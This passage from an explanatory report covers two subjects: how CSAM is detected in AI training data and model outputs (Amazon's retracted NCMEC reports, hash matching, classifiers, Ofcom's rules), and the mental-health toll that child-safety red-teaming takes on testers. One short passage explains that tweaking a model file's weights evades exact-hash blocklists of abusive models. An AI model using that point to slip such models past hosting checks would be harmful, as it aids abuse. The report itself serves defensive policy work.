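LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from the IWF, the Canadian centre and Stanford, including the 1,008 from the audit. Many of the removed links were probably already dead. The new version helped later developers, but it could not change models already trained on the old one or delete the copies that people had downloaded.

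A scan that finds no matches also does not guarantee a safe model. Abuse images that are not on the hash list can remain in the data, and a generator may still produce CSAM by combining concepts it learned separately (concept fusion).

### What training-data scans did to NCMEC's totals

About three-quarters of the AI-related reports that NCMEC initially counted for 2025 came from scans of training data, and nearly all of those were mistakes.

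Amazon scanned billions of files from the public web and reported 1,098,047 of them to NCMEC. After human review, it concluded that 4,376 were CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6 per cent. Amazon gave the same figures in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. The retraction almost certainly explains why NCMEC's total for the year fell from 1.5 million to just over 400,000.

Other companies made more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). With Amazon's reports, that makes about 1.11 million of the original 1.5 million. The 2024 total was 67,000, so training-data scans also account for roughly three-quarters of the apparent rise.

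Even without Amazon's false matches, the total rose about sixfold. Training data explains very little of that rise, since it accounts for only 3 or 4 per cent of the remaining reports. NCMEC's breakdown shows that the rest cannot simply be attributed to generated images either.

The figure of 12,000 reports is hard to reconcile with an NCMEC official's statement to Bloomberg in January 2026 that companies other than Amazon had made just "a handful". The 12,000 figure is probably more accurate, because NCMEC published it later as part of a breakdown of the whole year.

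Amazon's software made about 250 false matches for every real one, even though it rarely flagged harmless pictures. If Amazon scanned two billion files, the lowest number that "billions" allows, the software wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,800. Real CSAM was so rare in the data that even this small error rate produced far more false matches than real ones.

Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately chosen an "over-inclusive threshold". This is sensible for removing training data, because losing a million harmless pictures out of billions matters little to a developer, but it works poorly for reporting, because every false report takes up a hotline's time. A developer could use a loose threshold to decide what to delete, and a stricter one, followed by human review, to decide what to report. It would need legal advice on the files that only the loose threshold flags, because American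 law requires a company to report apparent CSAM once it knows of it.

The reports were also of little use to investigators. Amazon said it lacked details about where the data came from, and the head of the CyberTipline called the reports "inactionable". Amazon has since given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed files, and NCMEC saw significant improvements in Amazon's reporting in early 2026.

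The public misunderstood the figures on AI-related reports partly because one checkbox covers several kinds of material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies tick "Generative AI" for a newly generated image, a written request for one, or an old photograph found in training data. In July 2025 the New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year under a headline about AI-generated images. Six months later, Bloomberg found that 78 per cent of those reports came from Amazon's scans of training data.

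Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for sending useless reports and NCMEC for an ambiguous form, which seems fair. NCMEC replied that it was modernising its reporting system, though companies decide how much to disclose, and that Amazon had supplied neither the files nor their hashes. But Pfefferkorn went too far in concluding that reports of AI-generated CSAM are "very low-volume", because NCMEC later counted about 182,000 for 2025, including attempts to make such material.

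### Why matching cannot replace red-teaming

Suppose an authorised tester runs 1,000 pictures from an image generator through PhotoDNA and finds no matches. This shows only that none of the pictures closely resembles a listed abuse image. All 1,000 could still be illegal, because matching has nothing to compare a new image with. Matching might, however, catch a model that reproduces a known abuse image from its training data.

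Hash matching can also check a picture only after the generator has made it, and by then a tester without a legal defence may already have committed the offence of producing it.

Matching is more useful when people upload pictures to an AI tool. Amazon's Bedrock, a service that gives businesses access to AI models, automatically rejects and reports known CSAM, according to The Star. This kind of check can stop an offender from using an editing tool to alter a listed photograph of a real victim, but it will not stop someone from uploading an ordinary photograph of a child, because that photograph is on no list.

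Hotlines can also add a generated image to their lists once analysts have reviewed it. Platforms can then block copies of that image, but the generator can produce a different one within seconds.

### Classifiers for new images

A classifier estimates how likely a picture is to be CSAM from what it shows, so it can flag pictures that nobody has catalogued. Some classifiers are trained on real CSAM held by a hotline. Others combine separate estimates of whether a picture is sexual and whether the person looks under 18. All of them need a threshold, and setting it involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as in the lighthouse example.

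Developers can run classifiers on training data, uploads and a generator's output. Filtering the output can stop an illegal image from reaching the user, but the image will have existed briefly on the company's computers. Another kind of classifier checks the user's prompt and can block it before the generator starts.

Without a lawful public test set, outsiders struggle to find out how well these programs work. Suppose one company reports that its classifier catches 98 per cent of the abuse images in its test, and a competitor reports 95 per cent in a different test. A buyer cannot tell which classifier is better, because the second test may have been harder.

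Testing on lawful pictures can be misleading. In the Polish hotline study, the detector that scored higher on lawful images did much worse on real reports. A classifier that works well on photographs may also do worse on synthetic images, and a test set made from last year's generators may be out of date.

Kale and colleagues want governments to fund bodies such as NIST to create a way to benchmark these tools publicly. The images would not need to be public. Companies could send their classifiers to a hotline, which would run them on the same secure collection and publish the scores. The hotline would have to keep adding new material and limit how often a company could resubmit, to stop companies from tuning their classifiers to the test.

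### Lists of known abusive models

Some hosting sites also use hashes to block models. They compare each uploaded file with a list of models known to be specialised for CSAM and reject any that match. The site does not have to run the model, and exact matches are reliable enough for the site to remove files automatically.

These lists use cryptographic hashes, so they match only exact copies. A model file is a long series of numbers, and changing one of them slightly gives the file a completely different hash while leaving the model's behaviour almost unchanged. People can also change the hash innocently, for example by saving the file in another format. A list can therefore stop people from passing on the listed file, but not a modified version of it.

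Kale and colleagues call for hashes that tolerate minor modifications, as perceptual hashes do for pictures. Such hashes are harder to design for models, because two files can contain very different numbers and still behave alike. Methods that examine a model's weights or internal activity can recognise a file that isn't on any list, but they raise false alarms. A site could check files against the list first, then apply those methods to the files that don't match.

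Compiling the list is also difficult. According to Kale and colleagues, it can mean visiting sites dedicated to child abuse, which exposes researchers to legal risk and distressing material. A hotline or police force is better placed to do this than a hosting company.

### Ofcom's new rules

On 16 November 2026 the British regulator Ofcom extended its hash-matching requirements under the Online Safety Act. Pornography sites will have to use hash matching to find and remove CSAM, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), and other platforms will have to use it against terrorist material. The department describes these requirements as laws introduced that day, but Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that they still need Parliament's approval and would take effect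 in February 2027.

Matching may be harder to apply fairly to terrorist material than to CSAM. A match shows that two files look alike, but not why someone posted the file. There is almost never a lawful reason to post CSAM, but a news report may include part of a propaganda video.

In May, Ofcom also recommended hash matching for intimate images shared without consent, using a database such as StopNCII. It expected the measure to take effect in the autumn.

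The November rules go beyond known images and will require large platforms to look for uncatalogued CSAM, but only in content that users share publicly. Martin reports that Ofcom dropped a plan for automatic fraud detection because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting CSAM images. Without a public benchmark, outsiders cannot easily check whether that confidence is justified.

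Ofcom has a separate power to order a company to use accredited software to find CSAM, including in private messages. The government's accuracy standards for such software came into force only in September, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced that it had accredited any tool. If Ofcom publishes the accuracy scores when it accredits one, buyers will have some of the evidence they now lack.

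## What does this work do to testers, and what protects them?

Testing AI models for extreme content probably causes lasting distress in some of the people who do it, but nobody has measured how often. The best figures come from content moderators and police officers, who view similar material but don't have to produce it. Moderators and officers with supportive employers and colleagues tend to report fewer symptoms. Software that makes images less vivid may help too, but trials have measured its effect on passing emotions rather than on lasting harm.

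The main concern is secondary trauma, meaning trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering, including through images. Typical symptoms are nightmares, intrusive memories and emotional numbness.

### Playing the offender

Moderators decide what to do with harmful material that other people have posted, while red-teamers try to get a model to produce it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this work "interactional labor". The tester plays a malicious user, works out what harm that user might want to do, gets the model to help, records the result and starts again. Someone testing for racist content may first spend hours reading white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors write.

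Pendse and colleagues argue that this work adds guilt to the ordinary effects of exposure. They borrow the idea of moral injury, which is distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Testers who succeed in getting a model to produce an abusive picture have caused that picture to exist, whereas moderators who remove one have limited the harm it can do. A red-teamer quoted in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) suggested "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work" as a motto for the profession.

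The argument that testing can cause moral injury rests mostly on analogies with other jobs. American veterans who killed someone in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. Some actors have had nightmares about their characters' traumas or begun to confuse the characters' thoughts with their own. These comparisons make moral injury plausible, but testers don't kill anyone and usually know that the scenes are artificial.

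A virtual-reality experiment comes closer. Researchers repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which participants believed they were giving a person electric shocks, with a computer-generated character as the victim. Participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, which were weaker when they communicated with her only by text. Knowing that a victim is artificial therefore doesn't entirely prevent distress, and images may be harder on testers than text. But the experiment measured stress only during a short session, so it doesn't show whether the distress lasts.

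### What red-teamers report

The most direct evidence comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI systems, and interviewed 22. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red-teaming, and most of them also did other content work. The researchers found participants through contacts and referrals in the summer of 2023.

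Zhang and colleagues report that the better people were at getting a model to misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. Across all three kinds of work, participants described feeling guilty outside working hours, sleeping poorly and being unable to watch films involving violence or danger to children. One described the job as "scarring my brain for money", a quotation the researchers lightly edited.

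The survey averages are milder. Participants rated their sleep between fair and good, and rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. People who spent more hours with the material tended to sleep worse, but the correlation was moderate. Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on it, while 61 per cent of all participants spent 30 to 40 hours.

Zhang and colleagues later showed their findings to 14 content workers, who were less inclined to recognise moral injury than most of the other problems. This is weak evidence against moral injury in testers, because it is supposed to affect them most and only one of the 14 identified as an AI tester.

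Pendse and colleagues rely on this study and press accounts to say that red-teamers are experiencing traumatic distress. These sources show that some are, but not what proportion. The three papers also don't independently confirm one another, because Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote all of them. Pendse and colleagues also mention a more reassuring result from Anthropic, which measured its red-teamers' well-being and found that they felt positive about their tasks.

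*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still describes psychological research on red-teamers as limited, including research on how the psychological risk to them varies with the severity of the content.

### Content moderators

In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. With such a high response rate, the results are unlikely to reflect only those with the strongest feelings about the job. About a third of respondents had seen CSAM at work, and three-quarters had seen hate speech.

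The moderators answered ten questions about their distress over the past week, and 24.4 per cent scored in the moderate-to-severe range, compared with 17.2 per cent in a study of students. Their average score was 10.7 out of 40, compared with 4.7 in a study of the general population. The moderators were also young, with an average age of 30, and nobody had measured their distress before they took the job. The survey shows that they were more distressed on average than the general population, but not how much of the difference the work caused.

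An earlier online survey by Spence and her colleagues found moderate-to-severe distress in 34.6 per cent of moderators. Anyone with the link could respond, so moderators harmed by the job may have been more likely to take part. Pendse and colleagues report 93.1 per cent for what appears to be the same survey. The lower figure is safer to cite because it comes from the team that ran the survey.

Moderators in the newer survey who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher for distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly and monthly groups scored about the same as those who saw it less often. This suggests that daily exposure is the main danger. But moderators reported how often they saw content that *they* found distressing, and someone who is already struggling may find more of the same material distressing. Poor mental health may therefore explain some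 of the link by raising reported exposure.

Self-completed questionnaires also cannot diagnose an illness. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) describes a stronger design that uses clinical diagnostic interviews and a comparison group of technology support and data-labelling workers. It warns that red-teaming could create similar risks if testers face repeated exposure, employer pressure and too little support.

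### Police who view CSAM

The largest of these studies surveyed 500 American police investigators and forensic examiners, who see the material that child-safety testers are trying to prevent (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues, 2023, *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material*). Almost two in five viewed CSAM on more than half the days in a typical month, and about one in six viewed at least 10,000 still images a month.

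The amount they viewed was almost unrelated to their symptoms. Years in the work and days of viewing per month made no measurable difference. People who viewed at least 5,000 videos a month had slightly more depression and anxiety, although Mitchell and colleagues do not mention this in their conclusions. People who often saw CSAM with violence beyond the sexual assault had slightly more post-traumatic stress symptoms.

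The two studies asked about different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the survey of moderators. Mitchell and colleagues counted days, images and videos, whether or not the viewer found them distressing. Police officers may also cope better because they have chosen the work, their colleagues respect it, and it can lead to an arrest or the rescue of a child.

Another explanation is that the officers most harmed by the work had already left. The survey reached people through police conferences, training courses and a mailing list, so it would have missed many who had changed jobs. Its results therefore don't show that a new tester could safely look at 10,000 images a month.

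### Violence, data labelling and the Kenyan cases

There is less evidence on lawful violent content, although testers can produce it in large amounts. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people who labelled videos of car accidents felt less negative if they watched pleasant videos during breaks. This shows a short-term effect on mood, but not how someone would be affected by spending a year asking a model for pictures of mutilated bodies.

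The most alarming figures on moderators come from Kenya, where a psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with PTSD. Their lawyers filed the medical reports in a Nairobi court in December 2024, as part of a lawsuit against Meta and the outsourcing company Samasource. The psychiatrist assessed people who had joined the lawsuit and volunteered for an examination, and had no earlier assessments for comparison. The diagnoses may well be correct, but they cannot be used to estimate how common PTSD was among all the company's moderators.

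Workers for the same outsourcing company had also labelled text for OpenAI, including descriptions of child sexual abuse, to help build a safety filter. In a January 2023 TIME article, four of them said the work had left them mentally scarred. Four interviews cannot show how common such harm is either, but they suggest that a text-only test, which carries less legal risk in the United States, can still harm the person reading the results.

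Individual cases can at least confirm that the injury occurs. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with PTSD as a possible example of secondary trauma.

### What carries over to red-teamers

A tester who looks at hundreds of abusive images faces much the same exposure as a moderator or an investigator, so it is reasonable to expect some of the same symptoms, particularly when the images are realistic or violent. Symptom rates among moderators are harder to apply to testers, because moderators may make thousands of decisions in a shift, often in 10 to 30 seconds each, whereas the red-teamers in Zhang's survey typically worked with harmful content for an hour and a half at a time.

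Testers may also lack something that helps the police, which is learning how a case ended. Investigators who learned this more often had fewer symptoms, but a tester who gets a model to invent an abused child has no case to follow and nobody to rescue. The closest equivalent is for the developer to tell the tester what it fixed because of the test. A tester may take comfort from knowing that the child is imaginary, but that comfort disappears if the face resembles a real child's or if the model may have learned from real abuse images.

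Testers could also find it harder than moderators to get a diagnosis of PTSD. Gillespie and colleagues note that the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, includes repeated exposure to traumatic content at work among its criteria for the disorder. A generated picture can show an event that never happened, and clinicians might disagree about whether viewing it counts as such exposure. A tester with the same nightmares as a moderator could then have a weaker claim for compensation.

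### Which protections have evidence behind them?

No controlled trial appears to have shown that any of the usual protections reduces trauma symptoms in people who view extreme content for a living. Short experiments have tested ways of altering the content, and surveys have compared workers who use a protection with workers who don't. Mitchell and colleagues compared more protections than anyone else:

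| Protection | Police who had it or often used it | Depression and anxiety | Post-traumatic stress symptoms | General well-being |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer wellness programme | 62% | Fewer | Fewer | Higher |
| Talking to other officers on the case | 37% | Fewer | Fewer | Higher |
| Preparation before first exposure | 29% | Fewer | No link | Higher |
| Sessions with a mental health professional | 21% | No link | Fewer | Higher |
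| Taking breaks from the material | 52% | No link | Fewer | Higher |
| Turning sound down or off | 53% | No link | No link | Higher |
| Making the image smaller | 12% | No link | More | No link |
| Changing the image to black and white | 0.4% | No link | No link | No link |
| Mental health screening beforehand | 6% | No link | No link | No link |
| Rotation or time limits | 4% | No link | No link | No link |

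All these links are weak. The strongest, between wellness programmes and fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The results for wellness programmes and the link between breaks and fewer post-traumatic symptoms remained when the researchers allowed for other factors. The links between symptoms and talking to colleagues or seeing a professional did not.

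A survey taken at one moment cannot show what caused what. It seems more likely that people who are already struggling shrink the images than that shrinking them causes trauma. A survey may also find no link because too few people used a protection to test its effect. Only two of the 500 respondents often changed images to black and white, and only 21 worked for agencies with rotation or time limits.

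### Blurring, greyscale and sound

Experiments on altered images are more encouraging. In a study by Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan, summarised by Park and colleagues, people who reviewed blurred or grey images reported more positive emotions and did the task as well as before. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) let reviewers uncover parts of a blurred image when they needed to, which reduced distress further. In a later study of video, blurring and greyscale had little effect on accuracy, and participants thought a cartoon effect helped most with unpleasant scenes.

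These experiments measured how people felt around the time of the task. They give a good reason to blur content by default, since blurring has little downside, but they do not show that it prevents PTSD.

Park and colleagues' own experiment shows why liking a tool is poor evidence that it works. They asked 80 people, in four groups, to moderate 100 comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the original text. The other three each saw a version that hid who was being insulted, softened the insults or did both, with an option to reveal the original.

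People in the groups with altered text rated the comments as less hateful. Three-quarters of those who judged the softened wording said it protected them, but their mood fell and their fatigue rose about as much as in the group that saw the original comments. Accuracy stayed between 75 and 80 per cent, but people with softened text took 25 or 26 minutes instead of 18. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also lasted less than an hour for most people, so it could not detect a benefit that builds up over months.

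*Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) points out that blurring can hide what a moderator needs to see. This is a particular problem in child-safety testing, where a tester may need a clear view of a face and body to judge whether an invented person looks 15 or 20. A sensible compromise is to show every image blurred and let the tester reveal only the part needed to make that judgment.

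Sound becomes a bigger concern for testers as models produce more video. Pendse and colleagues report that moderators found media with sound much more affecting. In the police survey, officers who turned the sound down or off reported higher general well-being, but no fewer symptoms. Testers lose little by muting a clip when the pictures alone show whether the model has failed.

### Time limits, rotation and the right to refuse

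Limits on viewing time are a reasonable precaution, but nobody knows where to set them. The moderator survey suggests avoiding daily exposure, while the police survey found no safe or unsafe number of days. Rotation reduces each person's exposure but exposes more people to the material. With CSAM, more staff would also need legal permission.

No trial has directly tested whether the right to refuse a task protects testers. The nearest evidence is that officers with more control over the work assigned to them had fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. After the researchers allowed for other factors, only the link with depression and anxiety remained.

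Gillespie and colleagues warn that employees may not be in a position to refuse a red-teaming request. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports that crowdwork platforms, which offer freelancers small online tasks, give workers few ways to foresee or avoid distressing ones. One participant in Zhang's workshops called the description of a vacancy on their own team "absurdly vague". Testers can't meaningfully consent to a job without knowing what kinds of content to expect. They also need to be able to withdraw later without losing pay, since they may not know their limits until they reach them.

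### Counselling, colleagues and confidentiality

The evidence on workplace counselling is mixed. In Spence's earlier survey, moderators who used it were no better off than those who didn't. In the newer survey, those who used it had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but no less general distress. The benefit could be larger than these results show, because people in distress have more reason to seek help, which makes users look worse off compared with non-users. About 61 per cent of all the moderators said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40 per cent thought it improved their mental health.

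Worries about confidentiality were more clearly associated with poor mental health. About three in ten moderators were at least somewhat concerned that the service might not be private, and they reported more distress and secondary trauma. The survey can't show whether the worries or the symptoms came first. *Protecting the Protectors* found a similar pattern among British police officers and staff who investigate CSAM. Those who reported more barriers to support were more likely to withdraw from other people or try to ignore the problem.

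Red-teamers may be less likely than others to use the support available to them. Everyone in Zhang's survey had access to professional support and 72 per cent used it, but only five of the nine red-teamers did. One said the work hadn't affected them enough to need it. Organisers should be careful about taking low use as evidence that testers are unharmed. Gillespie and colleagues criticise the organisers of a public red-teaming event for treating unused on-call therapists as a sign that the event had been safe.

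The evidence that talking to colleagues helps is somewhat more consistent. Pendse and colleagues report that, in an earlier study, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, and the police survey found the same association before adjustment for other factors. One moderator compared turning to family for support to exposing them to "second-hand smoke". Colleagues already know the work, so a tester can describe a bad day without explaining the job.

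Pendse and colleagues also suggest that testers "de-role", as some actors do after a performance, using a routine such as a change of clothes or place to separate themselves from the character. A tester could use a separate computer account for playing offenders, then discuss the session with someone before going home. Testers could also work from a list of requests that somebody else wrote. A red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that this helped because "I didn't come up with this". Both ideas address guilt, which blurring cannot, but neither has been trialled with red-teamers.

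### Screening and resilience training

Employers can try to select people who are less likely to suffer harm, or train workers to cope. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) studied both together at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that screens all applicants for moderation jobs with a psychological test and gives those it hires regular training during paid hours. The researchers followed 311 moderators who mainly reviewed highly graphic or otherwise extreme material.

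On a scale from 10 to 50, average scores for secondary trauma were 21.1 in the first three months of the job and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months. Burnout rose slightly. Savio and colleagues take the stable trauma scores as a sign that the programme may protect people.

The averages may be misleading because only 131 of the 311 participants completed the last survey. Those 131 started with an average trauma score of 20.2, compared with about 21.8 for the 180 who didn't complete it. The average score of the 131 rose by about one point, which is small enough to be chance. Some of the 180 had not worked there long enough to take the last survey, but others may have left because of the job. The study also had no comparison group, and all the researchers worked for TaskUs.

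Savio and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to deny some moderators the training to create a comparison group. That objection is fair, but it does not rule out comparing two programmes, or varying how much training people receive, as the researchers suggest. TaskUs could also introduce a new version at different offices on different dates.

The study can't show whether screening works either, since everyone in it had passed. In other professions, a history of trauma is linked to secondary trauma, so there is some reason to ask applicants about it. But applicants who need the job have an incentive to hide it, and those who do may be reluctant to ask for help later.

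### Keeping people from seeing the output

Automated testing reduces testers' exposure most directly, because one program can write the requests and another can judge the results. Hash matching can spare people from viewing known images again, and methods that examine a model's weights or internal activity may avoid creating new images.

Automation also changes what the remaining human reviewers see. Suppose a model produces 1,000 pictures and 50 are harmful. Without a classifier, a reviewer looks at all 1,000, and one in 20 is harmful. If a classifier flags 60 pictures, 45 of them harmful, the reviewer looks at 94 per cent fewer pictures, but three-quarters of the pictures they see are harmful. Somebody must also check a sample of the other 940 to find out what the classifier missed.

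Total exposure has fallen slightly, from 50 harmful pictures to 45, while the ordinary pictures that gave the reviewer some relief have almost disappeared. To reduce exposure substantially, the developer would have to let software make most decisions and have people check only a small sample. Pendse and colleagues add that people may be left with the strangest and most disturbing cases, because automated tools handle familiar ones better. Gillespie and colleagues fear that companies will then spend less on supporting the few reviewers who remain. Employers should therefore measure how many harmful pictures each person sees rather than how many the software removes.

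### Who bears the risk?

Companies often give this work to people with the least protection. Gillespie and colleagues describe red-teaming shifting from employees to outside suppliers, often overseas, and to volunteers. The moderators in the TaskUs study, nearly all of whom worked in Southeast Asia or India, at least had paid time for support. But a participant in Zhang's study said that well-being sessions "are not for vendors", and Pendse and colleagues cite a contract moderator who had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist.

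Confidentiality agreements can make matters worse. A developer has good reason to keep a successful jailbreak secret, particularly one that produces CSAM. But a tester who has signed a broad agreement may be afraid to tell a therapist, or even a former colleague, what the work involved. Pendse and colleagues think that such agreements may not cover a tester's emotional experiences, but testers shouldn't have to rely on that interpretation. The agreement could state that testers may discuss the nature of the material and its effects on them with a clinician, as long as they don't reveal the requests or share any images.

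Secrecy also helps explain why the evidence is so thin. Gillespie and colleagues point out that an employer who monitors testers' well-being may increase its legal liability if the results are bad. Without monitoring, the employer can say that it knows of no problem. The company in Spence and DeMarco's survey would not let them share the data.

### What employers owe

Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, British employers must protect their employees' health, including their mental health, as far as is reasonably practicable. The Act also gives them duties towards other people their work may affect, so they keep some responsibility when they hire contractors. The equivalent general duty in American federal law covers hazards likely to cause "death or serious physical harm", which fits psychological injury poorly. American workers have had to rely more on lawsuits and state compensation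 schemes.

In the best-known lawsuit, moderators in the United States accused Facebook of failing to protect them from psychological injury caused by graphic content. Facebook settled in 2020 for $52 million, with at least $1,000 for each of more than 10,000 current and former moderators, many of whom had worked for contractors. It also promised counselling and tools that would mute sound and show videos in black and white by default. The settlement is a useful example for red-teamers, but it set no binding rule because it did not decide whether Facebook had broken the law. Spence and DeMarco also mention a Spanish court's ruling that a moderator's mental illness resulted from the job.

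These cases make it harder for an AI company to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger. A company that asks testers to produce extreme content knows more about what they will see than a social network knows about what its users will post next. The company can warn testers, plan their exposure and arrange support before the work begins.

Britain's planned scheme for authorised testers could make such steps a condition of approval. It could also require confidential health assessments before testers start and regularly afterwards, including after they leave. Each organisation may have only a few testers, so an independent body would need to combine the results without identifying anyone. The combined results would provide the baseline and the follow-up of leavers that existing studies lack.
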